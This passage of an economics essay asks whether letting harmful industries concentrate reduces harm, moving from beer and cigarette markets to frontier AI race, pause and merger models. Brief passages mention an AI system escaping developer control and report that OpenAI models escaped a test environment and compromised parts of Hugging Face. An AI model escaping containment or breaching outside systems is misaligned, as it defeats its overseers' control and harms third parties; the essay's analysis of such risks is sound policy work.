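An authority could limit the policy to existing products, but the boundary is hard to draw. Hemel asks whether low-carbohydrate beer is a new product or a variety of an old one, and says e-cigarettes raise similar questions. He concludes that this objection probably won't decide the matter, since nobody knows which effect is larger. That seems fair for beer, which people have made for thousands of years. In a young industry, the products are still taking shape, and the promise of monopoly profits could influence them much more.

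### Lower costs and higher output

Backhaus's objection also applies to legal products, because a merged company may produce more cheaply. Hemel answers that production costs are a loss to society, just as external harm is, so reducing them is good.

Hemel imagines a monopolist that can brew beer for nothing, while each beer still does $4 of harm. It sells 5 beers at $5 each, instead of the 4 at $6 it sold when each beer cost $2 to make. The harm rises from $16 to $20, but buyers gain $12.50 and the monopolist makes $25, so total surplus is $17.50, up from $8. When beer costs nothing to make, the best number to sell is 6, so the monopolist is still selling too few. Hemel describes 5 as more than the best number because he uses 4, which was the best number at the old cost.

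Hemel concludes that Backhaus "states the case too strongly". Hemel is right about beer, because the cost saving in this example would make society worse off only if each beer did more than $13.50 of harm. But many crimes do far more harm than they earn for the criminal. Total surplus also includes a gang's profits, which many people would refuse to count as a benefit. If only the amount of crime matters, a cost saving that leads to more crime is bad, as Backhaus thought.

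Cigarette makers seem to save little by being large. Bulow and Klemperer found that Philip Morris, with half the US market, had average costs only 5 cents a pack lower than those of Lorillard, which had less than a tenth of the market.

### Undoing a merger when the harm falls

A government can cut a tax when a product becomes less harmful, but it can't easily separate two companies that have merged. Hemel imagines self-driving cars ending drunk driving. If the harm in his beer market fell from $4 to $1 a beer, monopoly would go from being $8 better than competition to $4 worse.

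He jokes that a shortage of cheap beer to drink in self-driving cars is the last social problem anyone should worry about. He also argues that concentration won't last unless something permanently keeps competitors out, because new companies will enter and lower the price.

This reply creates a difficulty for the proposal, because if new companies can enter easily, they will also undo the cut in output while the product is still harmful. The cigarette companies faced this problem when small manufacturers selling cheap cigarettes raised their share of the US market from about 0.1% to about 1.1% in roughly a year, and the 1997 settlement included provisions to deter newcomers. Market power that lasts long enough to reduce the harm is likely to be hard to remove afterwards.

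A powerful company may also buy the product that would reduce the harm. In December 2018 Altria, the largest US cigarette maker, announced a $12.8 billion deal with Juul Labs, the largest US e-cigarette company, and the FTC challenged it. *An Analysis of the Altria-Juul Labs Deal* (2021) treats cigarettes and vaping products as one market and considers the deal's effects on public health as well as competition. If vaping is less harmful than smoking, a company that profits from both may have a reason to slow the switch from smoking to vaping.

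### Larger firms and the politics of a tax

Hemel finds the political objection perhaps the most worrying. A larger brewer might be better able to block the alcohol tax that would make market power unnecessary, and it might also resist smaller measures such as calorie labels.

His beer example supports the worry. Competing brewers make no profit whether or not there is a tax. The monopolist makes $16, and a $4 tax would reduce this to $4. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $12 lobbying against the tax.

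Hemel replies that a monopoly also makes the industry smaller. It has fewer breweries in fewer congressional districts, along with fewer workers and customers to take its side. He then considers what would happen if the authorities announced that they would go easy on beer mergers until legislators passed a beer tax:

- The merging brewers would oppose the tax even more strongly.
- Craft brewers might support the tax because they feared a giant competitor, or oppose it because the giant's high prices would let them charge more.
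- Drinkers would have less reason to oppose the tax, since they would pay more either way and the tax would at least fund public services.
- Campaigners against drunk driving might push harder for the tax because they resented the brewers' profits, or lose interest because people were already drinking less.

Hemel can't say which effects would be strongest. He compares the decision to swapping tiles in Scrabble, which makes more sense when a player's current tiles are bad. If a tax has almost no chance of passing, an authority has little to lose by changing the politics.

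The history of cigarette taxes is mixed evidence. In 1998 the cigarette industry, in which four companies held about 98% of the market, helped defeat a large tax increase in Congress. But average federal and state taxes rose from 56 cents a pack in 1997 to $2.21 in 2009. Concentration evidently did not enable the companies to block every tax increase, although taxes might have risen faster without it.

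A current dispute about antitrust also centres on political power. In *Economics or Populism?*, the legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp (2026) describes an "antimonopoly movement" that wants the law to focus on large firms' political influence. Hovenkamp rejects this and defends the mainstream view that antitrust should protect competition. Hemel's proposal would weaken competition and might increase large firms' influence, so neither side has much reason to welcome it.

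### Why beer passes Hemel's test and cigarettes may not

Hemel does not want authorities to relax enforcement for every harmful product. He thinks that the case is strongest under these conditions:

- People consume far more than the best amount, and the merger would raise prices only modestly.
- The buyers are fairly well off or are also harming themselves, and the outsiders who suffer are relatively poor.
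- The seller can't easily charge each buyer a different price.
- The product has been around for a long time.
- A suitable tax has little chance of passing.

In his view, beer does well on this test. Taxes on alcohol are far below almost any estimate of the harm. The federal beer tax has stayed the same in dollars since 1991, so inflation has reduced its real value, and average state taxes have fallen considerably in real terms since the 1960s. Beer is also an old product, and brewers can't charge every drinker a different price.

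This case is weakest on distribution. Hemel relies on the damage that drinkers do to their own health and gives no figures for their incomes. Another reason for caution is that sellers in the Connecticut liquor study charged the highest markups on premium brands, rather than setting markups in proportion to alcohol content.

The case for letting cigarette makers concentrate is more doubtful, mainly because legislators have shown they will tax cigarettes. In 2000 the US health department set a goal of $2 a pack in combined federal and state taxes by 2010, and the average had passed that by 2009. In 2014 smokers paid $1.18 a pack in tax in Missouri and $7.17 in Chicago, including local taxes.

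Hemel cites an estimate by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Koszegi that the best tax lies between $1 and $10 a pack, depending on how far smokers' choices conflict with their long-term wishes. Both the Missouri and Chicago rates are within that range, so an authority can't use the estimate to determine whether cigarettes are still too cheap in either place. Even if they were too cheap in Missouri and too expensive in Chicago, a merger of national cigarette companies would probably raise the price in both.

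## What restricting output would mean in frontier AI

When brewers merge, they sell less beer, which reduces the harm from drinking. The same argument works for frontier AI only if market power reduces what causes the harm. But AI developers have several kinds of output, and a monopolist would normally cut sales, which are probably not the most dangerous kind.

### Sales, release, speed and capability

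A developer can restrict output by selling less access to its existing models. It can also finish a model but release it later or to fewer people. It can take longer to build the next model, or decide not to build models beyond some level of capability. Events in 2026 showed that a developer can do one of these without the others.

On 12 June the US government banned non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it. The ban restricted who could use the models, which had already reached their full capability.

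Other restrictions affected when models were released. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and that the company decided to release it in stages. Anthropic had earlier withheld a Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns. By May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched that model's capabilities.

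OpenAI slowed model development in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some models or work, but that neither was stopping.

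*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests restricting capability through a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models for customers. IFP, a US think tank, likewise suggests that if automated AI research became too dangerous, companies could move computing power and staff to inference and new applications. Under either plan, customers would probably get more AI, whereas a monopolist would give them less.

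A cut in sales could even speed up capability research, if the developer moved the freed computing power there. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research in the model.

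Suppose a monopolist in this scenario halves its service to customers and keeps all its chips. If it uses the spare chips for capability research, that research speeds up by about a fifth. If it uses them for safety research, safety knowledge grows about two-thirds faster. It could instead buy fewer chips and do neither. The price of a subscription doesn't determine which of these it does.

### Harms that grow with use

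Some harms from AI grow with use, as the harm from beer does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how criminals use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when the report came out in February.

The half-markup rule can't yet be applied to frontier AI because nobody knows the harm per subscription. Suppose a subscription costs $8 a month to provide and a seller with market power charges $20. If demand is linear, the $12 markup helps society only if each subscription it eliminates would have done more than $6 of harm a month. Bengio and colleagues find that crimes involving AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

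The average harm per subscriber would overstate the harm a markup prevents, because a markup mostly removes harmless users. A student who finds AI mildly useful may cancel when the price rises, but a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars a month from scams won't. Closing fraudsters' accounts would target the harm directly.

Electricity use also grows with sales. But chips use electricity whether they are serving customers or training the next model, so a developer saves little electricity by moving chips from one task to the other.

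In Gan's model, the danger of losing control of AI grows with each month that a system of a given capability operates and with each step to a more capable system. It does not depend on the number of customers. This is a simplification, since a widely used system has more opportunities to cause damage, but a monopolist that halved its sales would still leave a huge number of copies running.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) offers a model closer to the beer market. According to a summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), a planner chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as a number of years. More use brings faster growth and a higher chance of human extinction. Less use therefore means less risk, but the planner does this by switching AI off for everyone, whereas a seller that raises its price keeps running the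 system for its remaining customers.

### A danger that comes with reaching a capability

Suppose the first system able to do AI research without human help has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control. Selling it to 50 million people instead of 100 million would not reduce the chance that it escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it. A monopolist that builds the system takes the same 10% risk that a competing firm would.

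Such accidents can happen before release. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

If a single developer can still reach the dangerous capability, slower development can at most delay it, as when a cartel leaves oil in the ground. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider the same problem for dangerous experiments in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they write that speeding up experiments that would have happened anyway "leaves cumulative risk unchanged". By the same reasoning, postponing them doesn't reduce the total.

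However, working more slowly reduces the total danger if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. For example, if the danger per month rises with the square of the pace, developers who work at half speed face a quarter of the danger each month for twice as many months, so the total danger is half as large.

Waiting can also be dangerous, because existing technology may cause a disaster in the meantime. Suppose that today's models carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month, and that moving to the next level carries a further 10% chance, whenever it happens. If developers take 12 months to make that move, the total chance is about 15%. If they take 24 months and learn nothing about safety, it is about 20%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that new technology can reduce danger, by providing protection or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the safest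 rate of progress is usually above zero and may be high.

So the case for delay depends on what developers learn while they wait. The AI Futures Project judged that moving at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's scenario starts from that figure and assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut it to 40%. For that to happen, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

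Nobody has measured that rate, and the benefit of the pause is very sensitive to it. Putting lower rates into Gan's formula, while keeping the 75% starting point, gives these results:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 40% |
| Half as high | 57% |
| Zero | 76% |

The effect of the pause also depends on how the developer uses its chips during it. Gan assumes that if they all go to serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed. It still grows because developers learn something from studying models in use, which is a reason not to delay every release.

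In another of Gan's policies, the developer puts every chip into safety research for a year and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest stays with safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario.

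Cutting sales helps in this case because it frees chips for safety research, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Like the brewer that could afford to take care but didn't, a monopolist would have the market power to stop selling for that long but would earn more by continuing to sell.

### What two years of delay would be worth

A simpler example shows how to weigh the benefit of delay against its cost. Suppose that launching a powerful AI system now carries a 10% chance of disaster, and that two years of safety work would cut this to 6%. Waiting gives up two years of the system's benefits and lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points. If we measure the loss from a disaster in years of those benefits, waiting pays when:

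0.04 × loss > 2, or loss > 50

The loss must therefore exceed 50 years of forgone benefits. If two years of work cut the risk only to 9%, the loss would have to exceed 200 years of benefits. If the work achieved nothing, no loss would be large enough, because the disaster would be just as likely two years later.

This calculation leaves a lot out:

- It treats the two years of benefits as lost for certain. Counting them only if the later launch would have succeeded lowers the threshold from 50 years to 47.
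- It gives future years the same weight as the present. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even benefits that lasted forever would be worth only about 33 years of benefits today, so losing them wouldn't be enough to justify the delay. A disaster would also have to destroy other things of value.
- It ignores the two extra years of ordinary life that people would have before a disaster that delay failed to prevent.
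- It assumes that nothing else goes wrong while the developer waits, and that nobody else launches a similar system first.

The loss from a 50-year delay depends on how good the system would be. If it made each year of life a tenth better, 50 years of its benefits would be worth only five years of life as it is now. Human extinction would be a far larger loss, so the delay would be well worth it.

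In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects much larger benefits. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI could raise this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and reversing ageing. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, even if the chance that it killed everyone were 97%.

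With his figures, the two-year delay is slightly worse than launching immediately. An immediate launch with a 10% risk gives people about 1,260 more years on average. Safety work during the delay cuts the risk to 6%, but roughly 5% of people die of other causes before the launch, so the average is about 1,254. If the safety work cut the risk to 5%, waiting would be better.

Bostrom finds that a short delay makes sense when progress on safety is very fast, because most of the danger soon disappears, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when the rate of progress is in between. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which would restrict release rather than research. The July escape is a reason to doubt that a model is harmless before its release.

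His calculation counts only people alive today. He notes that counting future generations too can make even very long delays worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

These disagreements concern how much safety work can achieve and whose lives to count. But both sides' arguments depend on safety improving over time, and it may do so even if AI takes over the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated safety researchers would still need enough time to make each generation of AI safe before building the next.

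### When the developer shares in the catastrophe

Most AI fraud harms strangers to the developer, much as a factory's smoke misses an owner who lives upwind. But a catastrophe that threatened everyone would also harm the developer, its rivals and their owners.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why developers might still not be careful, even for their own sake, when the winner takes nearly everything. Suppose two companies can each launch a system that costs $10 billion. The system has a 90% chance of working, which would earn $100 billion for the company that launches first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company $300 billion.

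The company that launches can expect to make $90 billion from the prize, minus $30 billion for the risk of catastrophe and $10 billion for the launch, which leaves $50 billion. The other company can expect to lose $30 billion, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe without a chance at the prize. Launching first is therefore worth $80 billion more than coming second.

If the catastrophe would cost each company $3,000 billion, the first company can expect to lose $220 billion and the second $300 billion. The difference is still $80 billion because both companies suffer the catastrophe whoever launches, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Each company would rather launch than let its rival do so, even though both would be better off if nobody launched.

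If the two companies merge, the new company counts both companies' losses. It still launches when each has $300 billion at stake, because it expects to make $20 billion, but it waits when each has $500 billion at stake, because it expects to lose $20 billion. In the second case, a company acting alone would have launched even with no rival to fear, because it would expect to make $30 billion.

The merged company ignores everyone else's losses. If a catastrophe would also cost the public $20 trillion, the launch in the $300 billion case makes the company $20 billion and costs the public $2 trillion on average. Doubling the harm to the public would not change the company's decision. Tan's measure of society's interest also adds up only the two players' losses. That makes some sense if the players are countries, as in Tan's main example, but not if they are companies.

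*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives several reasons why AI developers take too little care. Two of them involve effects on rivals, which developers would take into account if they merged. An accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, and safety research by one company helps the others. Suppose a safety project costs $6 billion and saves each of two developers $4 billion. Neither would pay for it alone, but a merged company would, because it would save $8 billion.

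Developers may also have too few assets to pay for the damage they cause. A company worth $500 billion could cover only 2.5% of $20 trillion in damage. Merging two such companies would raise that to 5%, which would still leave the public with 95% of the loss.

Trout also mentions the race for market share, which a merger might slow by removing a rival. Tan argues that a developer can wait if it knows its rival is far behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. In these arguments the benefit comes from changing when companies take a risk, so it doesn't require a cut in sales.

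### Benefits that outsiders would lose

AI can also help people who neither buy nor sell it, as the neighbour's apple trees helped the beekeeper. If a research team uses AI to discover a medicine, patients may benefit without using AI themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that people already use AI in healthcare, science and education. IFP warns that slowing AI down could deprive society of faster growth and new cures.

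The half-markup rule should therefore use the harm to outsiders minus the benefit to them. Suppose each subscription does $10 of harm a month and brings outsiders $7 of benefit. The net harm is $3, which would justify a markup of up to $6, rather than the $20 that the harm alone would justify. If the benefit were $12, competing developers would already be selling too little, and any markup would make things worse.

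Many of these benefits depend on how widely people use existing models, while the worst dangers depend more on how capable the next models are. A high price would reduce the benefits without necessarily reducing those dangers. That is why the AI Futures Project and IFP would shift computing power towards serving customers.

### Whether a monopolist innovates more slowly

Cutting sales doesn't by itself slow a monopolist's research, but a monopolist may have less reason to do research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that the profits from a monopolist's invention partly replace profits it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

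Suppose somebody invents a way to brew each beer for nothing instead of $2. The beer monopolist's profit would rise from $16 to $25, so it would pay up to $9 for the invention. A brewer in a competitive market makes no profit. If it alone had the invention, it could sell 8 beers at just under $2 each and make almost $16, so it would pay nearly twice as much as the monopolist.

The result changes if an outsider could use the invention to take over the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the monopolist may then be willing to pay the most for it. The monopolist makes $25 if it gets the invention and nothing if the outsider does.

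| Who might buy the invention | Profit with it | Profit without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with no possible rival | $25 | $16 | $9 |
| Brewer in a competitive market | $16 | $0 | $16 |
| Monopolist that an outsider could replace | $25 | $0 | $25 |

Both effects can appear in the same industry. *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets* (2026) models a company that launches rockets and runs a satellite network. In the model, the company's position deters new satellite networks but attracts new launch companies.

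In 1942, Joseph Schumpeter gave another reason to expect more innovation from large firms with market power. Such firms have profits to spend on research, and they can expect to keep more of the reward because fewer rivals will copy them. This could matter a lot in frontier AI, where training a model is very expensive. A merger that raised profits might pay for a larger training run than either company could have afforded alone.

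The evidence from other industries doesn't settle the matter. According to *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024), a 2005 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues suggested that the relationship between competition and innovation has an upside-down U shape. More competition tends to increase innovation when firms are closely matched, because each wants to get ahead of its rivals, but tends to reduce it when one firm is far ahead, because those behind have less to gain from catching up.

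*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on competition, says that in industries such as hard drives and microprocessors, competition's effects on innovation probably matter far more than its effects on prices. If the same is true of AI, an estimate of the harm avoided through lower sales would miss the most important consequence of a merger.

Slower innovation counts against a monopoly in most industries, but it could be an advantage for dangerous AI capabilities if developers used the extra time to improve safety. If the merged company innovated faster instead, customers would pay more and the dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner.

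If two of several leading AI developers merged, other companies would still be trying to overtake the new one, so it would resemble the monopolist that would pay $25 for the invention. Only a merger that removed the threat of being overtaken would reduce that amount to $9, and the monopolist would still buy the invention if it cost $8.

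## Whether fewer AI developers would mean less risk

A merger between AI developers might reduce danger without reducing sales, by giving each remaining developer less reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make this argument with a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) recounts that in the 2016 model, each firm that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its rivals to do the same.

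### How competition moves resources from safety to speed

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. The first firm to reach AGI stands to gain enormously. A disaster would hurt everyone, even a firm that had stayed out of the race, as Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

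A simple example, not taken from the paper, behaves the same way. Suppose the first firm to build AGI earns $100 billion if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm loses $100 billion and no one earns the prize. The chance of disaster equals the share of its resources that the winning firm spent on speed. AGI would take one year on average if the whole industry spent all its resources on speed, and five years if it spent a fifth of them. Firms value money a year away at about 10% less than money today.

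If more firms share the same total resources equally, the results are:

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Average gain to each firm when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | $71 billion |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | $17 billion |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | $0 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 3.8 years | −$8 billion |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 years | −$13 billion |

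A single firm spends on speed only to get the prize sooner, but a firm with rivals also wants to stop them from winning it. With two equal firms, half of the successes that a firm brings forward would otherwise have gone to its rival. With five, four-fifths would have gone to rivals, so speed is worth more to each firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

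### Racing towards an expected loss

With four firms in the example, each expects to lose $8 billion when AGI arrives, but none stops. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, and it would give up its chance at the prize. Dziuda explains that firms in the model keep racing simply because "other firms are racing." Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows with the damage from a catastrophe.

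In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer of them than a critical number. When there are more, they race even though they expect to lose. The critical number is three in the paper's example, but it depends on the stakes and would be four if a disaster cost each firm only $50 billion.

The critical number also determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the chance that it brings disaster falls below the critical number and rises above it. Doubling every firm's resources in the example changes the chance of disaster as follows:

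| Firms | Original resources | Doubled resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 27.8% |

When firms have more resources, development is faster, so shifting a little more of those resources into speed brings AGI forward by less time. Firms that expect to gain from AGI then benefit less from hurrying, so they shift towards safety. For firms that expect to lose from AGI, holding back now delays the loss by less, so they shift towards speed.

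### Mergers, limits on chips and a public developer

Mergers can sometimes improve welfare in the model, but in the example most of the benefit comes from the final merger, which leaves a single firm. Going from two firms to one cuts the chance of disaster by 7.6 percentage points, while going from five to four cuts it by less than one point. If the real industry is similar, a merger between two of several leading developers would do little for safety, and a large reduction in risk would require a near-monopoly.

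A single firm still ignores the public's losses. Suppose a disaster would also cost the public $2 trillion. A planner who counted that loss, but not any public benefit from AGI, would accept only about a 2% chance of disaster, compared with the single firm's 14.5%.

In the model, limits on computing power or other resources would delay AGI, but they make it safer only if the number of firms is above the critical number, and make disaster more likely if it is below. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to restrict developers' chips or help pay for them.

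A government could also fund its own developer and tell it to put safety first. According to UChicago Harris, the model suggests that this could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the example, private firms become more careful only if the public project replaces one of them. If a public project that spends only 10% on speed replaces one of two private firms, the other cuts the share it spends on speed from 22% to about 19%, and the chance of disaster falls to 16%. If the public project enters as a third developer of the same size, the two private firms raise their shares slightly, to 23%, because they have one more rival. The chance of disaster still falls, but only to about 21%.

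This reduction in risk doesn't require developers to sell less. In the beer market, monopoly reduced harm because the markup led customers to buy less. The race example has no customers or prices, and the danger falls because the firms hurry less and do more safety work. If a merger also raises the price of AI, the lost sales are mostly an extra cost, so an authority can't use the half-markup rule to decide whether to allow the merger. It would have to compare what customers lose with the value of the lower risk. For example, cutting the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $20 billion.

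### Racing for a future monopoly

Rivalry between AI developers would fall if there were fewer of them, or if the winner stood to gain less. If one developer could dominate the market after AGI, firms are now racing partly for that monopoly. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself until rivals can't catch up. Its model compares competing blocs rather than companies, but a company that expected such a lead would also have a very strong reason to hurry.

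Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the hurry this prize could explain. The model adds several competing developers to the scenario from Gan's work on pauses, in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Each developer keeps 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

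If three developers were level and one sped up by a month, its chance of winning would rise from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize is three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, so the better odds would raise the faster developer's expected earnings by 2.5%. Getting the money a month sooner would be worth another 0.25%.

Waiting a month would therefore cost the developer 2.75% of what it expects to earn. A developer that waits alone reduces only its own third of the danger, so it waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points (measured as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when small). If the three chose one pace together, waiting would not change anyone's odds of winning, and they would take all of the danger into account, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction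 of only 0.25 points.

| Developers | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, choosing one pace together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

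The effect on customers is the opposite of that in the beer market. In the model, when three developers become two, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 45% to 84%, because less goes to capability research. But customers would wait longer for better models, and whether they end up better off also depends on prices, which the model leaves out.

If speed didn't affect who wins, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the improvement from choosing one pace together. But this share overstates the importance of the prize for winning, because the prize and each developer's neglect of the danger to others make each other worse. If each developer first counted all the danger its own research creates, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the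 two shares is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence that developers race for this reason. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, then set how strongly the prize depends on speed to produce that result. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no setting then produces the assumed race. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed race than in those general estimates, but the result still depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger.

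A larger prize for winning the race also raises the risk. In the main case, the prize is half of the industry's total value at the end of the race. The chance of catastrophe would be 49% if the prize were a quarter of the total and 81% if it were three-quarters. This is a problem for applying Pigouvian concentration to AI, because an authority that promised to tolerate a future AI monopoly would make winning more valuable, and developers might race harder before any monopoly existed. A credible promise to tax the winner heavily or break it up could slow them down.

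Tan finds that sharing the prize similarly weakens the incentive to deploy first, as does well-designed liability for unsafe systems. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to launch a $10 billion system, launching first was worth $80 billion more than coming second. If the winner had to give the loser 40% of the $100 billion prize, the difference would shrink to $8 billion. At 45%, each company would rather let the other launch.

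Publishing research would also remove the contest. If every developer in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, each developer's research would advance all of them together, so none could get ahead. Each would then have to consider the danger to the whole industry, and they would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

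### When a third rival could make the race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), by one of the three economists behind the AGI race model, reached a different result a year earlier. In its model, a single developer is safer than two, but two can be less safe than three or more.

Each player in this model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the player win, but a catastrophe occurs if any player passes a danger point whose location nobody knows. The danger therefore depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player that is stricter than a rival can loosen its restrictions to match without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless. How reckless they are depends on the player that most wants to win, and a merger between two careful developers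 would not change which player that is.

Adding players makes a small advantage less likely to decide the winner. In the simplest version of the model, when players are evenly matched, making a technology 1% more powerful raises its owner's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. Passing the danger point is as bad for a player that would have lost the contest as for one that would have won, so as players are added, the incentive to be cautious weakens more slowly than the incentive to be reckless.

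But by Polborn's formula, a third player makes the race safer only if the prize for winning is worth less than what a losing player gains from avoiding catastrophe. If the prize is worth more than that, a third player makes the race more reckless. If it is worth over five times as much, a fourth player does too. Someone who fears human extinction would probably consider the loss from a catastrophe far greater than any prize. A company that thinks mainly about its shareholders might not, because they can lose only what they have invested.

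The two models also treat safety differently. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources that a firm could have spent on speed, and adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources into smaller shares. In Polborn's model, restrictions use up no resources, but they make the technology weaker. Real developers both pay for safety research and restrict what their models can do.

Gan's results depend on a similar choice. The main version assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each additional developer instead adds its own danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three developers and weaker with four or five. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

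Nobody has tested these models on data from real developers, and no race to AGI has finished. The models agree that one developer would take less risk than two, but they disagree about whether going from four developers to three would reduce risk. This disagreement is a serious problem because a merger that leaves several rivals is much more likely than one that leaves a single developer.

### Safety that customers will pay for

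Competition can also encourage safety when customers suffer from unsafe products. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers or give bad legal advice. Trout argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because this work is hard to separate from improving the product. But Trout thinks developers neglect catastrophic risks, and points to reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

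*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. The agencies then negotiate their fees and can pay for further training of their own. If the model makes a mistake, such as giving a traveller unqualified legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The developer's only reason to invest in safety is that it can charge more for a safer model.

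Competition between the agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Suppose two agencies sell similar holidays and each makes $10 million a year. One pays for safety training that cuts its costs by a tenth. By Tsoy's formula, its profit rises to about $13.6 million before the cost of the training, while its rival's falls to $8.7 million. (This assumes γ = 0.8, which makes the products close substitutes, and a unit cost that falls from 0.5 to 0.45.) The first agency would be willing to pay $3 million for the training, although the two together gain only $2.3 million from it. Spending more than maximises combined profit can still be good for society, because travellers also benefit from lower prices.

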